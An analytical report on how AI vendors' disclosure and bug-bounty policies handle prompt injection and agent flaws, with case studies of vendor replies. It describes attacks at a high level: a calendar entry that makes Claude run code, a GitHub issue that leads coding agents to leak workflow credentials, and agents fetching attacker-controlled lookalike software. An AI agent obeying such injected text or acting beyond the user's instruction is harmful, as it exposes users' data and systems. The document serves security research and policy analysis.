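Bug bounties and CVEs work best for distinct flaws that the vendor can patch, and many AI flaws are not like this. In the policy that Piao and colleagues studied, OpenAI argued that problems with a model's security are not standalone vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. Google rejected jailbreaks for a similar reason, saying that complete mitigation might be infeasible, and added that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, adds that AI features have no exact specification. If a product is supposed to "respond helpfully", an unhelpful response may be something the model has always produced.

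Verifying a fix is also difficult. Suppose an injection succeeds in one attempt out of ten. If the vendor changes the model and runs the attack ten more times, there is about a 35% chance that every attempt fails even if the change did nothing (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The vendor needs 29 failed attempts in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Those attempts test only one wording of the attack, and the October 2025 test of published defences showed how well attackers can adapt.

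The counterargument is that which security goal an attack violates matters more than how the attack works. Piao and colleagues compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website reaches its database as a command. If either attack exposes customer data, the vendor has failed to protect it. On this view, the existing rules are enough because they already cover stolen data and unauthorised actions. The 82% of vendors without AI-specific rules may take this view, although some may not have considered the question.

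This reply is convincing for a hijacked agent. The vendor can accept the report without first making the model immune to hostile text, because it can block the route by which the data leaves, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. The reply is much less convincing for a false or rude answer, which may give the attacker no access to anything. It also does not settle how reliably an attack must work for a vendor to accept the report, or what counts as harm when the user clicked "approve". Vendors need some AI-specific rules for those questions, and Piao and colleagues note that Microsoft and Google, which process many reports, have written them.

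### Policies changed late

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with reports of harm and with academic research. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports, supplied 320 incidents involving the vendors in their sample. They also classified 260 papers on attacks against AI, published at four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024.

Vendors' policies lagged behind both research and incidents. By 2006, researchers were asking whether machine learning could be secure, and by 2012 there were public reports of AI incidents. The earliest policy change the team found dates from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor put extraction in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Most of the policy change happened quickly, with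 70% of the AI mentions in policies dating from 2023 and 2024, compared with 45% of the incidents and 46% of the papers.

The delay for prompt injection was shorter, but its length is uncertain. Piao and colleagues say the software company Asana accepted prompt injection in 2020, giving the month as March in one place and June in another. Willison didn't coin the term until September 2022, so Asana probably added it to its rules later than either date.

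A vendor may recognise a risk well before its disclosure policy covers it. In November 2019, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues published a guide for sorting AI security flaws at Microsoft, as a supplement to the company's criteria for ordinary security flaws. Microsoft therefore had a way to rank AI flaws almost four years before Piao and colleagues found model extraction in its disclosure policy.

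The comparison with incidents also mixes different problems. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%, while only 5% of vendors accepted reports about content of this kind. This is a real gap between what the public complains about and what vendors pay researchers to find, but a security team could reasonably leave much of this content to another team. News reports are also likely to miss quiet data thefts. For both reasons, the incidents are weak evidence that vendors have underrated attacks on agents.

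### What the largest vendors accept now

Several large vendors have revised their rules since Piao and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025. The wider industry may have changed too. According to 2025 HackerOne figures quoted by tianpan.co, the number of programmes with AI in scope rose by 270% and prompt injection findings rose by 540%. These figures are second-hand and come from one platform, and the starting numbers are not given.

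#### Microsoft

Microsoft's published severity table for AI flaws ranks prompt injection by its effect on another user. An attack that steals that user's data or performs privileged actions on their behalf is "critical" if it requires no click from the victim, and "important", one level lower, if the victim has to click. EchoLeak fits the description of a critical flaw. The table lists attacks that only manipulate the model's output as a separate case.

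When Microsoft (2023) introduced these categories in August 2023, it said it wanted outside researchers and its own engineers to have a common framework for discussing impact. The scale also affects payment. Microsoft says a researcher must show that a Copilot flaw is critical or important, and that it works on the latest version, to earn a bounty.

Microsoft's bounty rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot exclude prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone except the attacker. Microsoft also normally withholds bounties for types of flaw for which it is already investigating broad mitigations. A vendor could apply that clause to much of prompt injection, since the underlying weakness is well known. However, Microsoft reviews every submission and may pay for an excluded one under a more general policy, so excluding a flaw from the bounty does not mean Microsoft refuses to fix it.

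In the rules for its Copilot bounty, Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model directly to OpenAI. But a researcher who has hijacked Copilot may not know whether the fault is in the model or in the software Microsoft built around it.

Vendors also disagree about whether leaks of system prompts, the standing instructions that a vendor or developer gives the model, count as vulnerabilities. Microsoft does not count them. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, extracted system prompts from more than 80% of the 1,200 applications they tested on six platforms, and Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. Microsoft's position makes sense if the instructions contain nothing secret, but 1.6% of the leaked prompts exposed secrets such as access keys.

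In December 2025, Microsoft widened its bounties with a policy called "in scope by default", announced in *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research*. Microsoft now pays for any critical flaw that affects its online services, even one in another company's code, if no other bounty covers it, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update*. The change could help with agents, which often depend on tools from several suppliers. Microsoft later reported paying more than $20 million to 562 researchers in a year, up from $17 million to 344 the year before. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* attributes part of the increase to the new policy but does not say how much of the money went to AI flaws.

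#### Google

Google used to handle many AI reports under a programme for abuse. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defined an abuse risk as a feature that can cause unexpected damage when somebody uses it in an unexpected way. Google described such risks as "often inherent to product features", the phrase that Piao and colleagues took for their title, but it still accepted reports of them in any service its main bounty covered. It argued that the remedy was usually to add protections rather than disable the feature.

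In October 2025 Google moved AI flaws into a separate bug bounty programme. Its managers admitted that the earlier scope "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the highest base reward, $20,000, goes to attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as the Gemini apps. Stealing sensitive data from such a product earns up to $15,000. The article also lists prompt injection among the problems out of scope.

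Google probably accepts prompt injection as a means of harming a victim but rejects it as a demonstration of what the model can be made to write, which would explain why reports about its rules appear to conflict. heise's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* says that Google accepts injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples from Google's list: an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

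Google asks users to report complaints about content through the feedback buttons in its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that this feedback records the model version and the user's context, which the safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This approach is sensible for problems that no single patch can fix, but researchers who use the button give up the reward that makes careful work worthwhile.

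Google's Chrome browser has its own rules for agents. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, says the model that plans the agent's actions is "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection. Google has therefore added safeguards. A separate model that never sees the raw page checks each proposed action, the browser limits which websites the agent may use, and the agent is meant to get the user's approval before making a payment or sending a message.

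Google pays up to $20,000 for breaking through these barriers. The Hacker News (2025) lists the attacks that qualify: harmful actions taken without confirmation, data theft without an effective chance for the user to approve or refuse, and the bypass of a defence that should have stopped an attack. These criteria offer a practical answer to the objection that prompt injection has no discrete bug to patch, because Google can repair a check that failed to stop a payment. An attack that persuades the user to click "confirm" may not qualify, however, because the user approved the action.

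The amounts may have changed. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Google had lowered its Chrome payouts by May 2026 as AI tools made bugs easier to find. The article does not discuss rewards for agent flaws separately.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI has changed its position the most. Piao and colleagues had listed it among the vendors that accepted reports of AI problems through a separate channel but offered no reward. In March 2026 it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that may not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The programme covers third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or take a harmful action. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, except in occasional private programmes on particular dangers such as biological weapons.

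An attack has to work at least 50% of the time to qualify. This threshold makes a fix much easier to check, because an attack that still worked half the time would fail five times in a row by chance only about 3% of the time. But it also excludes attacks that could do considerable damage. An attacker who sends an injection with a 10% success rate to 1,000 users can expect to hijack about 100 agents.

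OpenAI also accepts reports of its agents taking other potentially harmful actions, if the researcher can show plausible and material harm. This wording does not require an attacker, so it could cover overreach. OpenAI judges problems outside its list case by case, looking for a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It now pays for reports of some problems with model behaviour but still prefers problems it can fix one at a time.

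#### Anthropic

The evidence on Anthropic is older, and its rules may have changed since. In 2025 Piao and colleagues counted it among the nine vendors that actively encouraged AI reports. Anthropic invited reports on the safety of its Claude models and had expanded its bounty to cover the safeguards around them, which Piao and colleagues attribute to a belief that safeguards improve with time and attention. OpenAI, by contrast, had argued that such problems did not suit a bounty. Piao and colleagues do not report how Anthropic's policy treated hijacked agents.

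#### One attack the rules handle poorly

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI agree most clearly about an email that makes an assistant send private messages to a stranger. All three accept this attack in principle as a security problem, although OpenAI requires it to work at least half the time. Their rules are less clear about an email that makes the assistant write a false summary, which then tricks the user into paying a fraudulent bill. In that case, the assistant itself leaks nothing and makes no payment. Microsoft would probably class the attack as manipulated output, Google might send it to product feedback, and OpenAI might consider it case by case. The victim could lose more money than in a data theft, but the researcher would find it harder to show that the agent, and not the user, caused the loss.

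## What do vendors answer when a researcher reports a flaw?

When a researcher sends in a working attack, the vendor applies its disclosure policy, which sets out what it will accept. Staff first try to reproduce the attack. They then decide whether it exposes a security problem, how severe the problem is, whether to pay the researcher, whether to change the product and whether to tell customers. Because these decisions are separate, a vendor can pay for a report without announcing the flaw.

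Vendors' published answers fall into roughly six outcomes. The table matches each to the nearest class in the reading grid, although the vendors do not use these labels.

| Outcome | Nearest class | Why the match is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with a CVE or advisory | Serious | The fix may close only one route to the same harm |
| Fixed quietly | Serious | The vendor may have thought the flaw too minor to announce |
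| Paid for, but treated as isolated | Serious for the bug, perhaps acceptable for the design | The vendor may be working on a redesign that outsiders cannot see |
| Intended behaviour | Acceptable | The vendor may also doubt that anyone would exploit it |
| Out of scope | Unclear | Another team may still fix the flaw |
| Another party's responsibility | Acceptable, because the vendor passes the risk on | The vendor may not regard the risk as its own to accept |

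In the disputes that researchers published in 2026, vendors usually argued about whether an attack exposed a flaw in their product. They rarely claimed that the attack would fail, so no outcome corresponds neatly to "theoretical".

### A calendar entry that could run code

In February 2026, the browser security company LayerX reported a flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that connect Anthropic's Claude to online services and to tools on the user's computer. They install with one click, like browser extensions, but run with full system privileges and no sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach). LayerX claimed in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* that a single Google Calendar entry could make Claude run an attacker's code. The user only had to ask Claude, in vague terms, to check the calendar and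 take care of what was there. LayerX counted 50 affected extensions and more than 10,000 active users, and scored the flaw 10 out of 10.

Anthropic declined to fix a flaw that LayerX reported in Claude Desktop Extensions. It told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. A threat model is a vendor's account of which attackers and situations a product should withstand. Anthropic described the extensions as a local development tool and said that users choose the connections and grant the permissions. In CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026), Anthropic spokesperson Jennifer Martinez said that users set the security boundary through their own settings and their computers' existing protections.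 She also acknowledged that prompt injection affects all language models and said Anthropic was working on it.

Anthropic's documented answer to LayerX's report is closer to "the user's responsibility" than to "intended behaviour", though the two overlap. In the statements that Infosecurity Magazine and CSO Online quoted, Anthropic talked about users' permissions and did not mention usefulness. LayerX's own report says only that Anthropic "decided not to fix it at this time". In the best-known version of the story, Anthropic put usefulness ahead of safety. The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* says Anthropic reasoned that the behaviour was consistent with a design that favours autonomy and that a fix would make the agent less useful, but it relies on LayerX's account for this.

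LayerX said that no confirmation prompt appeared during the attack, while Anthropic said that the user must have installed the tools deliberately and "granted permission to run them without prompts". Both statements can be true if the user had turned the prompts off earlier, but neither company said how many of the 10,000 users had done so. Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher, told CSO Online that agents from Perplexity, OpenAI and Microsoft ask before going beyond the user's instruction. Even a careful user might let a tool run without prompts for their own work and not foresee that a stranger's calendar entry could trigger it.

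The score of 10 is open to question, but the dispute matters less than the headlines suggested. Paz assigned the score himself, using two versions of CVSS. Under version 3, a flaw can score 10.0 only if the victim does not have to do anything. If the user's request to Claude counts as an action, the maximum is 9.6, which is still critical. LayerX had a precedent for not counting it, since Microsoft and the NVD had both scored EchoLeak as needing no action by the victim. In Expert Insights' *Claude Desktop Extensions Expose Over 10,000 Users To RCE Vulnerability*, Michael Bell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that the score "needs context" because the attack requires a particular combination of extensions. That requirement affects how many people are exposed, which a CVSS base score does not measure.

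Outside experts disagreed about whether this was a bug. Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai, told CSO Online that autonomous agents are meant to chain actions together, so the remedy is for companies to control which extensions they deploy. Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, replied in effect that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code, its coding agent, and then shipped the extensions without one. Lambros's argument is stronger, because an agent can combine a calendar with other tools and still ask before it runs code that the user never mentioned. Ben Alta himself thought Anthropic should improve its permission boundaries, though Paz estimated that such a change would take weeks and require a full redesign.

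On the reading grid, Anthropic treated the risk as acceptable and passed it to the user. Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro told The Decoder that he sees little wrong with taking such a risk consciously and in a controlled way. It is doubtful that people who installed an extension with one click took the risk consciously.

### The same kind of attack on default settings

Anthropic could point to the user's choice of extensions. That defence was not available when Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, attacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in each vendor's own code repository, using the default configuration. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, points out that the vendors could not blame a user's misconfiguration.

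Each of these agents works unattended in an automated workflow. For instance, when somebody files a problem report on a public project, an agent can read and sort it without a person approving each step. The workflow also holds credentials, such as keys that allow changes to the project's code. Meged showed that a stranger who filed a report could steal credentials or gain control of later steps in the workflow. He disclosed the findings in late July 2026 and presented them in full at the Black Hat security conference in August.

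#### Anthropic

Anthropic fixed three flaws in turn, according to an attendee's notes on the talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*. Meged first showed that an outsider could run commands and take every credential in the workflow, and Anthropic removed most of the agent's ability to run commands. Meged then found that the agent could still read files anywhere on the machine. Anthropic said that this was outside its threat model and that it had never meant the restriction as a security barrier, but that it would be interested in data theft. After Meged showed that credentials could leak this way, Anthropic closed the channel they leaked through. He then found another channel, and Anthropic fixed that too. The exchange took about three months.

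Anthropic's second answer shows that a verdict of intended behaviour can change. Coding agents are meant to read files and run commands, so neither action is a flaw in itself. Alex Plaskett of the security company NCC Group tried to separate intended behaviour from vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. According to Mitchell (2026), in *NCC Group maps security gaps across AI coding agents*, he argued that the line has often been unclear because the agents are designed to take such actions. Meged got Anthropic to change its verdict by showing a consequence that it considered harmful.

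Anthropic paid bounties across the rounds. It eventually assigned the identifier CVE-2026-54316, according to Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*.

#### Google

Google changed the trust rules in Gemini CLI, its coding agent for the command line. Its advisory of 24 April 2026, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), gives the flaw a CVSS score of 10.0 and credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. Gemini CLI had automatically trusted the folder it was working in whenever it ran unattended. In one mode, it had also ignored the customer's detailed list of permitted commands. Google reversed both behaviours. The first reversal was a "breaking change", meaning that some customers had to adjust their settings for their workflows to keep working properly. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* also lists the flaw as CVE-2026-12537.

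This was the clearest "serious" answer of the three, because Google removed an unsafe default even though the change burdened existing customers. It also made those customers responsible for reviewing each workflow and declaring whether to trust the folder. If a customer wrongly declares a folder safe, Google can point to that choice, much as Anthropic pointed to users' permissions in the LayerX case.

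#### OpenAI

In OpenAI's workflow, an early-stage agent with little authority could leave instructions that a more privileged agent in a later stage followed. OpenAI separated the stages, restricted what the agent could write, and documented that the file that had carried the instructions was untrusted input. Underhill notes that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable. Witts writes that all the flaws Meged found have been patched. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI repaired its own workflow and left customers to rebuild theirs. On that reading, OpenAI treated the flaw as serious in its own repository and passed part of the wider risk to deployers.

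### Does paying for each bug hide a design fault?

In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged says that Anthropic was right to pay him and treated him well. But he objects that a bounty pays for a single finding, so a vendor can pay generously each time and still treat every finding as isolated. If the same researcher keeps breaking the same part of the design in different ways, the vendor signals with each payment that "we consider this closed", even though the underlying exposure remains. Meged contrasts this with Google, which called its own change an "Update to the Trust Model".

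As he describes the design fault, the harness decides early that something is safe, and later components rely on that decision without checking it again. For the email assistant, the harness might approve reading a confidential attachment because reading changes nothing. If it then automatically posts everything the assistant has read to a shared page, the attachment leaks, even though each decision looks reasonable on its own. A patch that stops the assistant from reading that attachment doesn't add the missing check, so another attachment could leak the same way.

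Other researchers' reports support him. In January 2026, RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security told Anthropic about a flaw in the same GitHub tool that Meged attacked. The flaw could have let an outsider take over Anthropic's repository and so reach the projects that depend on it. According to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action*, Anthropic fixed the core problem within four days, rated the issues 7.8, paid $4,800 and continued to strengthen the tool through the spring. In June, Microsoft (2026) described another way to make the tool expose credentials. Anthropic had not given the part of the agent that reads files the same protection as the part that runs commands. Including Novee, three groups of researchers reached the tool's credentials within months.

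Each fix still makes an attack harder. Meged himself says that Anthropic's fixes were neither inadequate nor lazy and that each closed the specific hole. He had to find a less direct route every time, and many attackers would have given up. A patch can also reach users within days, whereas a redesign takes longer and may break their workflows, as Google's did. A vendor that refused to pay for individual bugs until it had a better design would leave users exposed and give researchers less reason to report anything.

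This reply is stronger if a product has a limited number of similar flaws, because paying for them one at a time will eventually make the next one hard to find. If the design keeps producing new flaws, the vendor will have to keep paying for them. Three flaws in about three months do not suggest that they were running out, and Meged says each patch showed him where to look next. The later attacks were also harder to detect, so the work became harder for defenders as well as attackers. Google lowered its Chrome payouts as AI tools made bugs easier to find, so searching for flaws in agents may be getting easier too.

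A bounty payment is poor evidence of whether Anthropic considered the design acceptable, because a vendor would pay for the bug whether it had accepted the underlying weakness or was replacing the design. Witts reports that Anthropic has since introduced new security capabilities for Claude Code.

### Paid for but not announced

The researcher Aonan Guan reported flaws in three agents that work with GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot Agent. An outsider could make each agent carry out commands by writing text on GitHub. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* indicates that all three companies paid bounties but did not publicise the flaws.

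According to the site vibecodehq, a weaker source than the news reports, Anthropic received its report in October 2025 and paid in November, and Google resolved its issue over the same two months. GitHub received the Copilot report in February 2026, initially dismissed it, then reopened it and paid in March. Also according to the site, none of the three assigned a CVE or published an advisory.

A vendor can defend not publishing an advisory or CVE when it repairs a flaw on its own servers and customers have nothing to do, although Microsoft published a CVE for EchoLeak even then. This is harder to defend for tools that customers build into their own workflows, because some customers pin the tool to a particular version. In its April advisory, Google told such customers of Gemini CLI to upgrade. Without an advisory, they may never learn that they need to upgrade, and the scanners that companies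 use to find vulnerable software have no CVE to match.

Quiet fixes also distort the public record of which risks vendors consider serious. A vendor that pays for a flaw report and fixes the flaw has treated the risk as serious, but if the vendor publishes no CVE or advisory, anyone who counts them would conclude that nothing had happened. GitHub also reversed its answer, so a researcher who had published only its first reply would have recorded a refusal.

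### One report, ten replies

Vendors' answers are usually hard to compare because each vendor receives a different report. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison possible in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* by reporting one kind of attack to many companies and printing the replies in full. The attack exploits an agent's tendency to get names wrong. When a user asks for popular software, the agent may fetch something with a similar name that an attacker controls, and the attacker's code may then run on the user's machine.

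The companies have different roles. GitHub hosts code, and ClawHub is a marketplace for "skills", which are add-ons for agents. Cline and Cursor make coding agents, while OpenClaw and NanoClaw are assistants that people run themselves. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI develop models, and some of them also sell agents.

| Company | Reply in 2026 | Answer | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 4 February | Not a security risk; out of scope | The fault lies with models and agents, and GitHub's controls still work |
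| Cline | 4 March | Will consider warnings or guardrails | The risk exists wherever people use language models |
| Cursor | 23 March | No bounty | The rules exclude asking the AI to run untrusted instructions |
| Google | 22 April | Filed a bug for the product team to assess | None |
| OpenAI | 6 May | Out of scope | The report concerns what a model writes |
| OpenClaw | 6 May | Closed as out of scope | A trusted operator installed the skill |
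| Anthropic | 7 May | Closed | The report concerns model behaviour and other companies' products |
| xAI | 7 May | Out of scope; referred to its safety team | The report concerns the model |
| ClawHub | 16 May | Agrees there is a risk; evaluating changes | Agents choose the wrong name, and the marketplace has its own checks |
| NanoClaw | 23 May | Not a vulnerability | The damage stays inside the agent's isolated environment |

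Seven of the ten companies rejected the report, although xAI's safety team later said it was processing such reports for evaluation. Cline, Google and ClawHub left open the possibility of a change, but none of the ten promised a fix. Only ClawHub questioned whether the attack would work as described, saying that its reviews and scans block malicious skills. Spira and colleagues had published only harmless copies on ClawHub, so their experiments do not show whether that is true.

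GitHub said that the reported issue "does not present a security risk" because nobody had bypassed any of its controls and anyone may create a project under an available name. It still acknowledged "a risk arising from LLM hallucinations" and agents' behaviour, so it was assigning responsibility rather than dismissing the danger as theoretical. Its point about its own platform is reasonable. Anthropic, an agent vendor, gave a similar answer, saying that the agents in the report were other companies' products.

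The replies from Cursor and OpenClaw are less convincing. Cursor compared the attack to a user asking the agent to fetch an untrusted project, and OpenClaw argued that a trusted operator had installed the attacker's skill. But holding users responsible for what they install makes sense only if the agent installs what they asked for, and in this attack the user asks for the genuine software and the agent substitutes something else. ClawHub described the problem more accurately as an assistant "silently converting requests into incorrect slugs" (a slug is the short name that identifies a skill).

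NanoClaw's answer is the clearest example of a vendor treating a reported flaw as intended behaviour. Its developers assume that anyone who gains access to an agent can take all the data the agent can reach, so they isolate each agent from the others and from the rest of the machine. They treated the attack as confirmation that this design is necessary. They openly accept the risk within that limit, and users can decide which data to give each agent. If a user has connected an agent to a full mailbox, an attacker who gains access to the agent could still take all the mail.

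OpenAI's reply also shows how much depends on the exact product. In March it had opened its Safety Bug Bounty to reports of third-party text that hijacks an agent, but in May it ruled this report out of scope unless there was a "directly verifiable security impact on an in-scope service". This was possibly because the agents belonged to other companies, although OpenAI did not say so in the reply. Several answers read like standard text from staff who sort incoming reports, so they are good evidence of which rule a company applied but weaker evidence of what its security engineers thought about the risk.

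### A refusal based on the project's rank

Google's reward programme for open-source software declined reports about AP2, Google's protocol for letting agents make payments, "as OT2/OT3 tier" (Louck, 2026, *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*). Louck had notified Google, CoralOS and Fetch.ai on 6 July 2026 and set a 90-day embargo on the full details. Louck also independently filed three security advisories on GitHub. Answers from CoralOS and Fetch.ai were still pending when the paper appeared later that month.

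Under the programme's rules, a project's tier reflects how sensitive and critical the project is and affects the size of the reward. Google's answer therefore seems to concern the project's rank more than the quality of the evidence. Google may rank AP2's published code low, even though AP2 is a payment protocol, because the code is a reference for other developers and does not itself handle customers' money. This is a guess, since Louck quotes only the tier. The refusal does not clearly fit any of the three classes, because it could mean that Google accepts the risk, expects others to secure their own versions, or will repair the code without paying.

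### What separates the answers

Anthropic responded in opposite ways to reports of two similar attacks. In both the LayerX case and Meged's first report, text from a stranger reached an agent that could run commands. Anthropic declined to fix the first flaw but quickly fixed the second. The clearest difference is who had set the agent up to act. In the LayerX case, the victim had installed the extensions, granted permissions and asked Claude to deal with the calendar. Meged's attack required no action from anyone at Anthropic, and the agent was running on Anthropic's default settings.

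A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic is readier to fix flaws that threaten itself than flaws that threaten its customers. Meged attacked Anthropic's repository, so the stolen credentials would have been Anthropic's, whereas LayerX's attack endangered customers' computers. RyotaK's flaw, which Anthropic fixed in four days, also threatened the company's own code. These cases fit both explanations. Telling the explanations apart would require a flaw that harms only customers and works on default settings. EchoLeak was such a flaw, and Microsoft fixed it, which slightly supports the first explanation, although Microsoft may not decide as Anthropic does.

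A company's response also depends on where the fault lies. Companies readily accept a flaw when they can find a failed check in their own code, as Google did when its code ignored a list of permitted commands. When the harm comes from a combination of a model's mistake, a host's open registration and an agent's trust in what it downloads, as in Spira and colleagues' attack, every company can truthfully say that its own part worked as designed. ClawHub came closest to addressing this problem. It said it was considering whether to reserve risky names and check more carefully what an agent was about to install, though it blamed the agents for the original mistake.

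How much the loss of usefulness influences vendors' decisions is harder to isolate. LayerX's account of Anthropic's reasoning suggests that it can be decisive, but Google broke some customers' workflows to fix Gemini CLI. Vendors will evidently give up some convenience when an attack is severe and works by default. They may be less willing when the fix would remove something they advertise, such as an agent's freedom to combine tools. No vendor in these cases published an estimate of how much usefulness its users would lose from a fix, so outsiders cannot check the trade-off.

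These cases are public because somebody chose to publish them, and a dispute makes a better story than a flaw the vendor accepts and fixes. LayerX sells browser security and argued that agents confined to a browser are safer than Claude's extensions. Novee's Meged builds AI agents for automated penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, and advises companies to audit their agents. These commercial interests affect which products researchers attack, how they score what they find and which replies they print. They do not make the findings false, and vendors confirmed many of the findings with patches and payments. The published disputes are therefore a reasonable guide to the arguments vendors use when they refuse a report, but not to how often they refuse one.

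## What do vendors publish about the risks and testing of their agents?

Vendors choose which dangers to discuss and which test results to show in their safety reports, product documentation and letters to governments, whereas with a bug report they have to respond to a flaw that somebody else chose.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the broadest survey of this material. It covers 30 prominent agents on the market at the end of 2025. Twelve are chat assistants with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, and five are agents that operate a browser or a whole device. The other 13 are enterprise platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, on which companies set up agents for their own business processes. The index excludes agents that can only write code.

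The index has 45 fields for each agent, ranging from the developer's legal name to how a user can stop the agent. The entries are based on public information and corrections from the companies, though few companies sent substantive corrections. The index did not involve testing the agents, so it describes what vendors disclose, not how secure their products are.

### More about features than about tests

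Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluations, safety evaluations, third-party testing, capability benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 (56%) of the 240 entries in these fields across 30 agents, compared with 17% of entries in the index as a whole. An empty entry for known incidents may mean there were none, but customers can't judge how well an agent was tested if nothing about its testing is public.

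| What the researchers found in public | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Compliance with a security or quality standard | 25 |
| Bug bounty or disclosure programme | 18 |
| Reference to an AI safety framework | 15 |
| Sandboxing or similar isolation | 9 |
| Capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Any information on third-party testing | 7 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| System card for the agent itself | 4 |

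The items at the top of the table describe the company more than the agent. A certificate shows that an auditor has examined how the company runs its systems, and a bounty programme shows that the company accepts reports. Of the agents, 60% have a bounty or disclosure programme, which is close to the 64% of AI vendors for which Piao and colleagues found a reporting channel. Vendors publish much less about how an agent behaves when somebody attacks it.

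The number of agents with third-party testing is uncertain. Staufer and colleagues found some information about such testing for seven agents, but they list documented tests for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. They list none for ChatGPT Agent, although OpenAI has described working with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to find and fix security vulnerabilities in agents like it. The index may therefore miss some testing that vendors have mentioned elsewhere.

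Vendors of the most autonomous agents do not disclose much more. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents have the highest levels of autonomy, and vendors have disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them. The gaps are widest for enterprise platforms, where 66% of the safety entries are empty, followed by browser agents (60%) and chat assistants (44%). Claude Code is the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus have information in one.

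### Catastrophe for the laboratories, compliance for the platforms

Vendors that publish safety information differ on what "safety" means. Staufer and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google concentrate on catastrophic risks, misuse and autonomy. They typically ask whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or might pursue goals of its own. Vendors of enterprise platforms mostly treat safety as compliance and data security. They cite standards such as SOC 2, under which an auditor reports on a company's controls over customer data, and ISO 27001, which covers how a company manages information security.

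What a vendor publishes suggests which risks it regards as serious. The laboratories have frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that set out how they respond when a model becomes dangerous. A risk in such a framework can delay a release. Enterprise vendors publish certificates because corporate buyers ask for them, so for these vendors a serious risk is one that would lose them a customer or break a data protection law. The IBM developers who ranked data leaks first gave similar reasons.

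Neither kind of document has to cover the attack on the email assistant. Even if the model refuses to help with a weapon and the vendor guards its servers well, the assistant can still forward private messages because a stranger's email contains instructions to do so. Checking for this requires testing the whole agent, with its tools, permissions and confirmation steps in place. Few vendors publish such tests. Most rely on evaluations of the underlying model, which often comes from another company.

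Testing the underlying model cannot show what happens when an agent on HubSpot's Breeze platform reads a customer record that contains hostile text. Users decide whether an agent's action needs approval, and by default it does. But an agent that starts automatically, for instance when a record changes, can run in the background without approval. Breeze mainly works with a company's own databases and tools, which limits the damage outside the company.

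An enterprise vendor can test its agents' default settings, which is where Meged found flaws. It could reasonably argue, though, that customers configure their agents so differently that no single test would describe them all. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms offer guardrails that customers can set up, but document no sandboxing or containment.

### What a system card can settle

A system card is a developer's published report on the testing and known risks of a model or agent. It is unclear how many agents have one. Staufer and colleagues count four in their general findings (ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use). In a case study, they say only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a "dedicated" card, perhaps because they apply a stricter standard there.

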